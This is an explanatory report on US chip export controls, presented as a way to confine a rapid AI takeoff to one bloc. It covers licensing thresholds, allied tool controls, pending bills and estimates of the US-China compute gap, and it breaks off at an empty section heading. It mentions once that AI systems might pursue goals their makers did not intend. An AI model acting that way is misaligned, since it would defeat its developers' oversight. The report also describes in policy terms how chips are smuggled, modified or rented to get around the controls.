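# Semiconductor Export Controls as a Means of Keeping an AI Takeoff Inside One Bloc

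## The strategy of withholding chips, and the terms needed to follow it

Export controls are government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require the seller to apply for a license first. In October 2022 the United States imposed controls on exports to China of the advanced chips used to build and operate artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make those chips. These controls were the biggest change in decades in American policy on technology exports to China, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Japan and the Netherlands, which also produce advanced chipmaking tools, soon adopted similar rules. The United States has since revised its rules several times, most recently in November 2026.

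Governments have familiar reasons for controls of this sort, such as slowing a rival's military or protecting an industry. Some supporters of the chip controls hope for more. They expect AI progress to become very fast, perhaps within a few years, and they think that a country short of chips at that moment would fall behind and stay behind. Their reasoning is a chain of four claims:

1. The controls create a compute gap. Compute is the computing power that goes into training AI models, running experiments and operating finished systems, and the gap is the ratio between what the two sides have.
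2. The compute gap produces a capability gap, so that the better-supplied side has AI systems that can do more.
3. Rapid AI progress widens the capability gap, or at least fixes it in place.
4. The gap lasts long enough to matter.

*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, makes the full argument for withholding chips. It credits the controls with much of the American lead in compute, argues that this lead "compounds into algorithmic advantage," and concludes that prompt action might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in what the best systems can do.

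Each link can fail on its own. A rule creates no gap if chips reach China anyway or if China learns to make its own. In Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, called the November 2026 rule a big shift, provided it gets "at least half-hearted enforcement." The second link fails if Chinese laboratories get more out of fewer chips or copy American models. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* described roughly this situation in July 2025. Limits on chipmaking tools had badly slowed China's chip industry, yet Chinese models scored close to American ones on standard tests. Ten months later, Anthropic estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead.

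The third link requires fast progress to arrive while the gap is still open. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks compute will decide the contest, concedes in *Why America Wins* that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period comes only in the 2030s. For the fourth link, the lead needed depends on what the leader plans to do with the time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The Free World Must Prevail" (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, whereas two years might be enough.

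If each of the four claims has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent (0.8⁴). The figures are only illustrative, but they show why good evidence for one claim, usually the first, does not establish the others.

### Takeoff, and the unit that takes off

Takeoff is the period, short or long, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster, so progress accelerates. If the gains come from better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed, it is called a software intelligence explosion. This variant matters a good deal for the strategy because export controls act directly on chips and only indirectly on algorithms.

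A takeoff is local if one project, or a few, gets far ahead of everyone else during it. It is global if many projects advance together and keep learning from one another. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether a single project could pull ahead of the world, in an exchange that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" (reprinted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*), and by fast he meant weeks or hours. In the chip strategy, the unit is a bloc rather than a project. A bloc is a group of states that share access to chips and chipmaking tools. Here it is mainly the United States and its partners in Europe and East Asia, and its rival is China.

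Changing the unit from a company to a bloc makes the claim easier to satisfy in one respect, because no single company has to outrun all the others. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could stay level with each other throughout, as Hanson's picture would suggest, and the takeoff would still be local from Beijing's point of view. But the claim becomes harder to satisfy in another respect, because a bloc has far more ways in and out than a laboratory does, and its members have to keep agreeing on what to withhold.

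A large gap in compute between countries can leave only a modest gap between the AI projects that would go through a takeoff. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about five times China's stock of advanced chips in 2024, but American chips are spread among many rival companies. In the group's scenario, China pools two-thirds of its compute in one national effort, and the leading American project then has only one and a half to two times as much compute as the leading Chinese one.

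### What the chips do, and who makes them

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. To produce each fragment of an answer, a computer has to multiply and add billions of them, and most of these operations do not depend on each other's results. An ordinary processor works through them in small batches, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. The chip is so fast that fetching the numbers becomes the bottleneck, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. For the largest models, developers wire many thousands of these chips together in a data center.

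Developers use the resulting compute for training, experiments and inference. Training sets the weights of a new model. Experiments test ideas for better algorithms, usually on a smaller scale, before a full training run uses them. Inference means running finished systems for users. A shortage need not affect all three equally. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, released its R1 model in early 2025 and then had to restrict outside developers' access to it. AI Frontiers suggests this was presumably because the company lacked the chips to meet demand. During an intelligence explosion the three uses would overlap, because the AI systems doing the research would need chips both to run and to test their ideas.

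The supply chain for an AI chip begins with ASML, a Dutch company and the only one that sells machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), the technique for printing the smallest chip features. Each machine costs more than $100 million, and only a handful of companies have ever acquired one. American and Japanese firms supply other essential tools. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses this equipment to make almost all of the world's most advanced chips. The memory comes mostly from two South Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, with the American company Micron supplying less. Nvidia designs and sells the processor, but TSMC manufactures it. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips.

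Denial is possible because the supply chain depends on a few firms in a few countries. Washington has to persuade only a handful of governments, and it has leverage over most of them. In 2018 American officials began pressing the Netherlands to keep EUV machines from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Otherwise, the first machine would have reached China in 2019. According to AI Frontiers, the machines and the state money that would have followed them would probably have made SMIC the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Instead, it remained a marginal one. Even the CloudMatrix 384, the server the Chinese company Huawei built to match Nvidia, used wafers from TSMC and memory from Samsung, according to the AI Futures Project.

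Withholding technology gets harder toward the end of the chip supply chain. An EUV machine can weigh 165 tons, and its owner needs parts and servicing from its manufacturer. A finished chip fits in a suitcase, and a customer can rent one over the internet without moving it. Ideas are even harder to withhold. Aschenbrenner thinks a rival could learn the algorithmic recipe for a leading model in a one-hour call.

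### Who wants what

Aschenbrenner makes the most ambitious case. He wants an American-led alliance to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, with a lead of about two years. The alliance could spend part of that lead on safety, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Once it had clearly won, it would offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. He praises the chip controls as prescient but doubts that they will be enough, because China could rely on older chips, build more electric power than the United States, and steal the algorithms or the finished models. He calls most urgently for better security at American laboratories.

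The AI Futures Project worries most about AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and would prefer that the two countries stop racing and agree on an international framework. It addresses its case for chip controls to people who care more about the contest between the two countries, and tells them that nothing matters more than enforcement.

Anthropic wants tighter export controls, action against Chinese laboratories that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and wide adoption of American AI abroad. It also thinks safety talks with China would go better from a position of strength. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and stands to gain commercially from these policies, which is worth keeping in mind when reading its estimates.

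Nvidia, by contrast, has a stake in selling to China. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent, of its revenue in the three months to late July 2026, as Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reported from the company's filing. In an interview included in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Washington had made a mistake and he wanted to serve the Chinese market "for as long as we can." He argued that cutting China off could strengthen Nvidia's Chinese competitors. In November 2026 he briefly lost his post in a scandal over his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for diverting chips to China. Nvidia has since announced limits on its foreign sales and a tracking requirement for some overseas data centers, and it now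 supports legislation on remote access to chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

According to AI Frontiers, the Biden administration turned a broad effort to keep China's chip industry behind into one aimed explicitly at China's AI. Officials had been following the evidence that models improve predictably with more compute, and concluded that whoever controlled the chips could slow AI progress. In January 2025 the administration extended its license requirement to the whole world.

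The Trump administration dropped that worldwide rule before it took effect, and later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a strong chip though not its best. The administration's stated policy, as the Commerce Department described it in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, is to spread American technology around the world for legitimate commercial use while keeping sensitive technology from adversaries. Officials disagree about how to balance these aims. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, citing CNN, describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio pushing for the November 2026 rule while the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick resisted it.

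Beijing wants to prevent further controls and eventually stop depending on foreign chips. It condemned the November rule as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction," according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). It has leverage in critical minerals such as gallium and germanium, whose export to the United States it has banned before. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures that week while Xi courted Trump in person.

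### An edge, or confinement

People who say that the controls are working, or failing, often have different aims in mind. The weaker aim is a military or commercial edge. An edge is a matter of degree, so almost any added cost or delay for the other side contributes to it. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that the controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that Huawei had sold almost no AI infrastructure outside China because it lacked chips. Both effects count as successes by this standard, even if Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones. Most of Anthropic's paper also concerns this weaker aim, since it rejects the idea of a finish line and describes a continuing contest for advantage.

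The stronger aim is to confine a takeoff to the bloc, so that no outside project completes its own until the bloc has used its lead to make itself safe or to settle terms with everyone else. This aim is all-or-nothing, and a single theft could undo years of successful denial. Aschenbrenner himself points out that China could start its own intelligence explosion if it stole an AI system able to do AI research. The value of a lead also depends on the speed of the takeoff. He thinks a few months could be decisive in a rapid explosion, because they might separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. In a takeoff that lasted decades, the same few months would hardly matter.

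The United States so far seems to be pursuing an edge rather than confinement. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the November rule exempts the systems of online retailers and social media companies from its new restrictions. An administration set on confinement would probably not grant those exemptions or license the H200 for China. "Selling the other chips is a good thing," President Trump said on the day his administration issued the rule. Those who hope for confinement are relying on controls that Washington built, and keeps adjusting, for a more modest purpose.

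## What the export controls restrict

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the American export controls, which work mainly through licenses. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the present system, added advanced AI chips and certain chipmaking tools to a list of goods that need a license to be sent to China. BIS presumes it will refuse these licenses, but it reviews applications case by case for chip plants in China that belong to American or allied companies.

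BIS justified the rule mostly on military grounds. It said that China was using AI and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export licensing, described a broader aim to exporters in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022). She said the United States would no longer settle for a "relative" advantage in advanced processors and memory but would seek "as large of a lead as possible." According to the account in AI Frontiers, officials were also thinking of the link between compute and AI progress. That account appeared almost three years later, but the way BIS defined the restricted chips gives it some support.

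### The chip thresholds

BIS defines the controlled chips by their technical performance, so it does not need to define AI. Under the October 2022 thresholds, as Kendler described them, a chip needed a license only if it could both perform more than 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Fast links matter most when thousands of chips work on one problem, as in a large training run or a simulation of a nuclear explosion.

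Nvidia found a way around the second test. It slowed the links on the H100, its best chip at the time, and sold the result in China as the H800, which did AI arithmetic just as fast. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) relies instead on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

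MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically perform per second. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed manufacturers usually advertise. Many AI chips can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length puts the two speeds on the same scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits.

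The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimeters. For chips designed or marketed for data centers, the rule combines the two measures as follows.

| TPP | Performance density at which a license is needed |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
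| Below 1,600 | None |

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. That is more than three times the level at which every chip needs a license. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the multiplications by zero, but TPP is calculated without that shortcut.) The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs about 148 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of about 2,370. That is just over 1 percent below 2,400, so the chip needs a license only if its density is at least 3.2. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 2.9, roughly 9 percent below that threshold.

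The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. If an H100 were cut into eight equal parts, each would have a TPP of almost 2,000 but still a density of about 19, so it would need a license. If it were cut into ten, each part would fall below a TPP of 1,600 and avoid the restriction, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips. BIS, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily, also wanted to cover chips below the 2022 limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications."

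The government deliberately exempts processors for gaming and other uses outside data centers if their TPP is below 4,800, even though some are powerful. For the weaker data-center chips in the middle two rows of the table, a seller can sometimes notify BIS instead of applying for a license. The government can also set stricter or looser rules than the table. It required a license for the H20 in 2025 and has since allowed sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100.

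A more serious limitation is that TPP does not measure memory. Nvidia's H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training, but it had faster memory, so it could compete for some kinds of inference. Automated AI research would need inference as well as training.

### Chips and companies outside the United States

Controls on American goods alone would miss most of the supply, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and could make similar ones for Chinese designers. BIS therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to some foreign-made goods even if they never enter the United States. The rule covers a foreign-made chip that meets the performance thresholds if the chip is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Advanced chip plants everywhere depend on American tools,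 so the rule covers almost any advanced AI chip made outside China. A manufacturer in Taiwan or South Korea therefore needs an American license to ship such a chip to a Chinese customer.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) 2022 rule, a Chinese company may need an American license to send an advanced chip design abroad for manufacture if it developed the design with certain American software. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* required manufacturers to check more thoroughly what they were making and for whom.

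The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement to many countries besides China, to make it harder to route chips through them. BIS presumed that it would approve most of those sales, but the presumption does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

The Entity List restricts sales according to the buyer rather than the performance of the product. It lists companies and other organizations that BIS considers a threat to American security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a license to sell them American goods. In October 2022 BIS applied a broad version of the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organizations already on the list. BIS had added four of them in 2015 because it believed their supercomputers supported work on nuclear explosives. For these 28, the rule covers foreign-made chips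 and other items well beyond those that meet the AI thresholds. The list lets BIS cut off a particular company from ordinary technology without cutting off the whole country, but BIS has to know the company's name, and a new shell company won't be on the list until BIS identifies it.

### Tools and memory

The restrictions on tools are older than those on AI chips. The Dutch government has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, but this left China's chipmakers free to buy deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an earlier kind that uses light of a longer wavelength. A DUV machine cannot print the smallest features in a single pass, but a chipmaker can build them up over several passes, at greater cost and with more defects.

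The October 2022 rule restricted tools in two ways. It listed certain machines that only American companies made, and it also restricted ordinary American tools and components if they were going to an advanced chip plant in China. Kendler gave three definitions of an advanced plant:

- For processors, it makes chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat.
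- For working memory (DRAM), it makes chips with a half-pitch, a measure of how tightly the circuits are packed, of 18 nanometers or less.
- For flash storage, it makes chips with 128 layers or more.

A supplier that does not know what a plant makes has to apply for a license too. BIS also restricted parts that Chinese companies could use to build their own chipmaking tools. And it required American citizens, residents and companies to get a license before helping an advanced Chinese plant, even if all the equipment involved was foreign.

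The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended the controls to more types of chipmaking tools. With limited exceptions, these tools are used only to make advanced processors, according to *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), a summary by the American law firm Covington. Under American rules alone, Chinese buyers could have turned to Japanese and Dutch suppliers. In 2023 Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands extended its controls from EUV machines to the most advanced DUV machines.

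In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), restricting stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. That limit covered all the HBM then in production, and BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to stacks from South Korea. The restriction covers only stacks sold on their own. Memory already mounted beside a processor falls under the rule for that processor, so the H20 could still include HBM. In the same round, BIS restricted 24 more types of chipmaking tools and added 140 organizations to the Entity List.

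The controls still have considerable gaps. Most DUV machines are still legal to sell to China, and Chinese plants now have at least 340 of them, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC uses some of its DUV machines to make AI processors for Huawei. BIS also decides whether a plant is restricted by looking at what that particular facility makes, so a company with both advanced and older production lines can buy many tools for the older ones, and an inspector would then have to establish where the tools ended up. Foreign toolmakers can still provide parts and servicing for many of the machines in China, which would gradually produce fewer usable chips without that help.

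### How soon each kind of denial takes effect

Withholding chips affects AI systems within a year or two. Data centers can put new chips to work within months, and developers replace their models often. The effect is large because the stock of compute grows quickly. If China's compute would otherwise double every year, then after two years without deliveries China would have a quarter of the compute it would have had with them, even if every existing chip kept running. The effect also fades quickly once sales resume.

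Withholding tools takes much longer to have an effect. A chipmaker has to install a machine, tune its production process and raise the share of usable chips before it can supply a data center in quantity, so a missing machine reduces chip supply several years later. Buyers can also stock up in advance. CXMT and YMTC, China's main memory makers, have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security put the 2022 rule into force at once because it believed six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile parts.

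Servicing is the exception, because withholding it would take effect on a time scale closer to that of chip denial. IO+ estimates that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese plants would start to fall after 12 to 18 months.

The right mix of controls depends on when one expects an AI takeoff. If it begins by 2028, a ban on new chipmaking tools adopted now would come too late to have much effect, and nearly all of the controls' effect would have to come from limits on chips, rented computing and perhaps the servicing of existing tools. If it begins in the mid-2030s, the tool controls matter more, because by then China's chip supply could depend mainly on what its own plants can make.

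### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Three bills would close some of these gaps. By November the Senate had put all three into its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include them in the final text. None was law at that point, but Congress has passed the defense bill every year for half a century.

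The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. President Trump already opposes those sales, so the ban would mostly turn current policy into law. The bill also contains provisions against remote access to chips abroad.

To counter smuggling, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that exported advanced chips have some means of showing whether they have been diverted. The version passed by a House committee in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose among several methods, such as software that checks a chip's location or periodic audits of the data center. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that audits need to be random because an owner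 with advance notice can move the evidence. A year's delay is also long for anyone who expects a takeoff soon.

The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling China most of the DUV machines that they can still legally sell there. American officials would first negotiate with the allies and, if that failed, apply American rules directly to the allies' companies. The deadline for allies is 150 days according to IO+ and eight months according to Hindustan Times. The Dutch government has called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable." ASML earned 33 percent of its revenue in China in 2025, and Hindustan Times argues that such sales help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. It also expects a ban to hurt makers of cars and consumer electronics, since China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips.

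The bill originally banned servicing as well, but according to Eastland, negotiators have since softened it so that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines. If Washington gave that permission freely, China's existing machines would keep running, and the ban on new ones might not hurt its memory makers until they had used up their stockpiles.

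## How large the compute gap is

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute range from about 3:1 to nearly 50:1, mostly because they measure different things. Some count chips, while others add up the chips' computing power. Some also cover the stock built up over several years, while others cover only one year's production.

### The chips each country has

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives the smallest ratio. It projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, or about 3 to 1. (One heading in the paper says 4.8 million for China, but the items under it add up to 4.6 million.)

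This count treats all chips alike. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were H20s or a planned successor, and an H20 does 15 percent as much arithmetic as an H100. If all of them were H20s, they would have less computing power than 300,000 H100s. Many of the newer American chips are Blackwells, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100. CSIS acknowledges that these differences make the gap in computing power larger than the gap in chip numbers.

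Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and electricity behind AI, corrects for this by converting chip counts into H100 equivalents. Its *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The world had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to the group's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Probably only 12 to 16 million were running, because new chips take months to install.

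Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by then, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. That implies a Chinese total of about 1.9 million, or 9 to 10 percent of the world's. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts roughly 75 percent of the world's AI compute in the United States. If both are right, the American stock was about 15 million H100 equivalents, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute was about 8 to 1. The amount of smuggling is very uncertain, however. Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million would put the ratio between about 10 to 1 and 5 to 1.

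Two older estimates fall within or close to this range. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had 75 percent of compute in 2024, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent, which puts the US-China ratio at 5 to 1. It expected these shares to hold through 2027. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, who studies compute and AI policy, put the US share at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of a little over 6 to 1, although he also wrote of "roughly 10 times more compute capacity." The methods differ too much for these figures to show whether the gap grew between 2024 and 2025.

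Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is about 12 times what Chinese companies had bought legally or made domestically. These figures don't measure who uses the chips. If an American company owns a data center in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese company, the compute counts as American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use.

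The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes investments of more than $21 billion by large cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. It expects much of the resulting compute to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years. As of May 2026, American law allowed Chinese customers to rent compute even in data centers inside the United States. Neither CSIS nor Epoch AI counts rented compute as Chinese, so their figures overstate the gap between what developers on the two sides can use.

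### A year's production

Anthropic's paper reports that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. He multiplied the performance of each chip in the two companies' published plans by the number he thought each company could make.

The 4 and 2 percent figures come from his high case for Huawei, which assumes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case, with half as many chips, Huawei produces less than 3 percent of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. Anthropic therefore quoted the case most favorable to Huawei, without noting this in its paper.

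The high case, which McGuire considered very aggressive, has held up rather well. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch AI has since arrived at the same number. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips, halfway between McGuire's two cases. It estimates that they will equal 880,000 H100s, just under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents. Even at the end of its uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 percent.

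The gap is somewhat smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters for inference, than in arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its 2028 output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in arithmetic but 3.2 percent in memory bandwidth.

The ratio of about 26 to 1 between Nvidia and Huawei compares two companies, so it doesn't measure the compute gap between the United States and China. Nvidia sells worldwide, and Google and Amazon have their own chips. China has bought much of its compute abroad, and more than half of China's chips in CSIS's count were Nvidia models made for the Chinese market.

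The production figures give a rough idea of how the gap would grow if China had to rely on its own chips. The world's stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026. If that happens and the United States keeps its 75 percent share, it would end 2026 with about 45 million H100 equivalents. If Huawei's 880,000 were China's only addition, China would have about 2.8 million. The ratio would be 16 to 1, double what it was a year earlier.

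Chip exports could greatly reduce the American advantage in compute. IFP estimates that, with no exports or smuggling, the advantage in compute produced in 2026 would be between 21 to 1 and 49 to 1. The higher figure counts Blackwell chips' speed on 4-bit numbers, a format that some newer AI software can use. With unrestricted sales of the H200, the advantage would shrink to between 1.2 to 1 and 6.7 to 1, depending partly on how many chips Chinese customers wanted.

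Estimates of China's own production are less certain than these ratios suggest. IFP calculates that the American rule of January 2026 could allow sales of up to one million H200s, about four times the compute China could manufacture that year. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so IFP's estimate implies that China could make only about 250,000 H100 equivalents, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. Epoch AI's figure may be higher partly because it includes chips built with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. A million H200s would roughly double China's new supply in 2026 if Epoch AI is right, and multiply it by five if IFP is right.

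Anthropic also cites "one study" for a forecast that the American advantage would be roughly 11 to 1 if Washington tightened China's access to American compute. The paper does not specify the year or whether the ratio compares stocks or production, so it is hard to compare with the other estimates.

| Source | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips, end of 2025 | 3 to 1 |
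| AI Futures Project | Stock of advanced chips, 2024 | 5 to 1 |
| RAND | Total compute, 2025 | 6 to 1 |
| Epoch AI and IFP combined | Total compute, end of 2025, with smuggled chips | 8 to 1 |
| Anthropic | Compute available to each side under tighter rules | 11 to 1 |
| McGuire | Output of Nvidia and Huawei, 2026, high case for Huawei | 25 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Output of Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | 26 to 1 |
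| IFP | Compute produced in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21 to 1 up to 49 to 1 |

For a takeoff in the next year or two, the stock of compute matters more than the yearly output. The best estimate is that the United States had five to ten times as much compute as China at the end of 2025.

### From countries to projects

The gap between the leading projects depends on how far each country concentrates its compute:

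project ratio = national ratio × (leading project's share of American compute ÷ leading project's share of Chinese compute)

In the AI Futures Project's example, the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute, or 20 to 27 percent of the American total. The Chinese national project has 10 percent of the world's compute, or 67 percent of the Chinese total. So although the United States has 5 times as much compute as China in this example, the leading American company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

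More recent figures give a similar result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that the five best-supplied American developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents (range 1.25 to 2.19 million), Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory just under 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, 615,000. If China had pooled two-thirds of its 1.9 million H100 equivalents, its project would have had about 1.25 million. OpenAI would have had only 1.4 times as much, and the Chinese project would have ranked third in the world.

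The state project might even have had more compute for research than OpenAI. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users, which left perhaps 870,000 H100 equivalents for research and training. With no customers to serve, the state project could have used all of its compute for this work. OpenAI could also cut back its services in an emergency, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for its chips.

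China had not pooled its compute on anything like this scale. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, a gap of at least five to one. Pooling would also be harder than the totals suggest, because China's stock is a mixture of Huawei chips, several Nvidia models and smuggled hardware, some of which arrived in lots of a few hundred. McGuire notes that, according to DeepSeek's researchers, Huawei's 910C performs only 60 percent as well as an H100, although the two chips have similar specifications.

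The United States could concentrate its chips too, and the market is already doing some of this. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI's quadrupled again in 2026, it would end the year with about 7 million H100 equivalents. A Chinese project with two-thirds of the 2.8 million from the earlier calculation would have about 1.9 million, so OpenAI would have nearly 4 times as much, up from 1.4 times. Sales of a million H200s to China would reduce that to a little under 3 times. These rough numbers suggest that the gap between projects can change a great deal in a year, and that American export decisions are a large part of the reason.

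### Enough chips for one developer

CSIS argues that national compute totals are the wrong measure because China needs only one laboratory that can match the best American ones. It compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a country can be safe without matching its rival's arsenal. The largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 chips. CSIS thought China could already assemble that many and might keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and a million chips.

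Licensed sales would make the compute gap easier to narrow. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek about as much computing power as Colossus 2, one of SpaceXAI's main data centers, had in March 2026.

CSIS also expects China to hide how much compute it has. A large cluster could be built beside an aluminum smelter or a hydroelectric dam, where its demand for electricity would not stand out, and the United States might learn of a breakthrough only a year or two later. An American government relying on a measured lead would have to allow for undetected clusters and breakthroughs.

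Heim accepts that China can build a competitive model, and in the spring of 2025 he predicted that it would match American ones that year. But he thinks this is weak evidence about whether the controls work, because a shortage of chips affects a whole industry more than any single training run. With less compute, China can support fewer leading AI companies, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. Heim compares AI systems to employees whose number depends on the available chips. A country with ten times the compute could employ about ten times as many of them, including in AI research.

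The two arguments are compatible, since Heim describes a compute advantage and CSIS asks whether China can compete at all. CSIS's question matters more for keeping a takeoff inside the bloc.

Even so, CSIS probably underestimates how much compute that project would need. It judges China's chances by the size of a training run, and 100,000 H100s would be only about 6 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of its models. A project that had to run large numbers of AI researchers and test their ideas would need far more than one big cluster, so Heim's point about total capacity applies within a single project as well.

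CSIS thinks the advantage of concentration is temporary. It expects that, on current trends, training one leading model will take millions of chips by 2030. If so, China could no longer rely on a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips.

### Electricity and money

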